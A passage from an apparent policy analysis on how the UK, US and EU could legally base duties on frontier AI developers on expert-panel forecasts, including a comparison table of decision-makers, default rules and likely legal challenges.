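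The UK has no suitable AI law to amend. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the start of 2026, and none appears to have become law since. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes would create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models through voluntary agreements with companies, so it could run a forecasting panel now but couldn't impose a duty on them.

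### Compared with the United States

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the final say | A federal agency | The Commission | Whoever the Act names |
| If officials do nothing | The duty can probably start by default | Safer if the Commission has to confirm it | The Act can settle this |
| Likeliest legal challenge | The private panel has too much power | The Commission gave away its discretion or gave weak reasons | The minister followed the panel blindly or acted irrationally |
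| Closest existing law | The phone charge | The qualified alert | Temporary drug bans |
| AI law to build on | State reporting laws; federal drafts | The AI Act | None |

In both the US and the EU, the legally safest design uses a panel's median forecast reviewed by a public authority, and the weakest uses a market price. The EU has an advantage because it already has an expert panel and a regulator with the power to restrict models. The scientific panel could start giving the AI Office quarterly forecasts as advice, which would let the EU run most of the two-year trial without new legislation.
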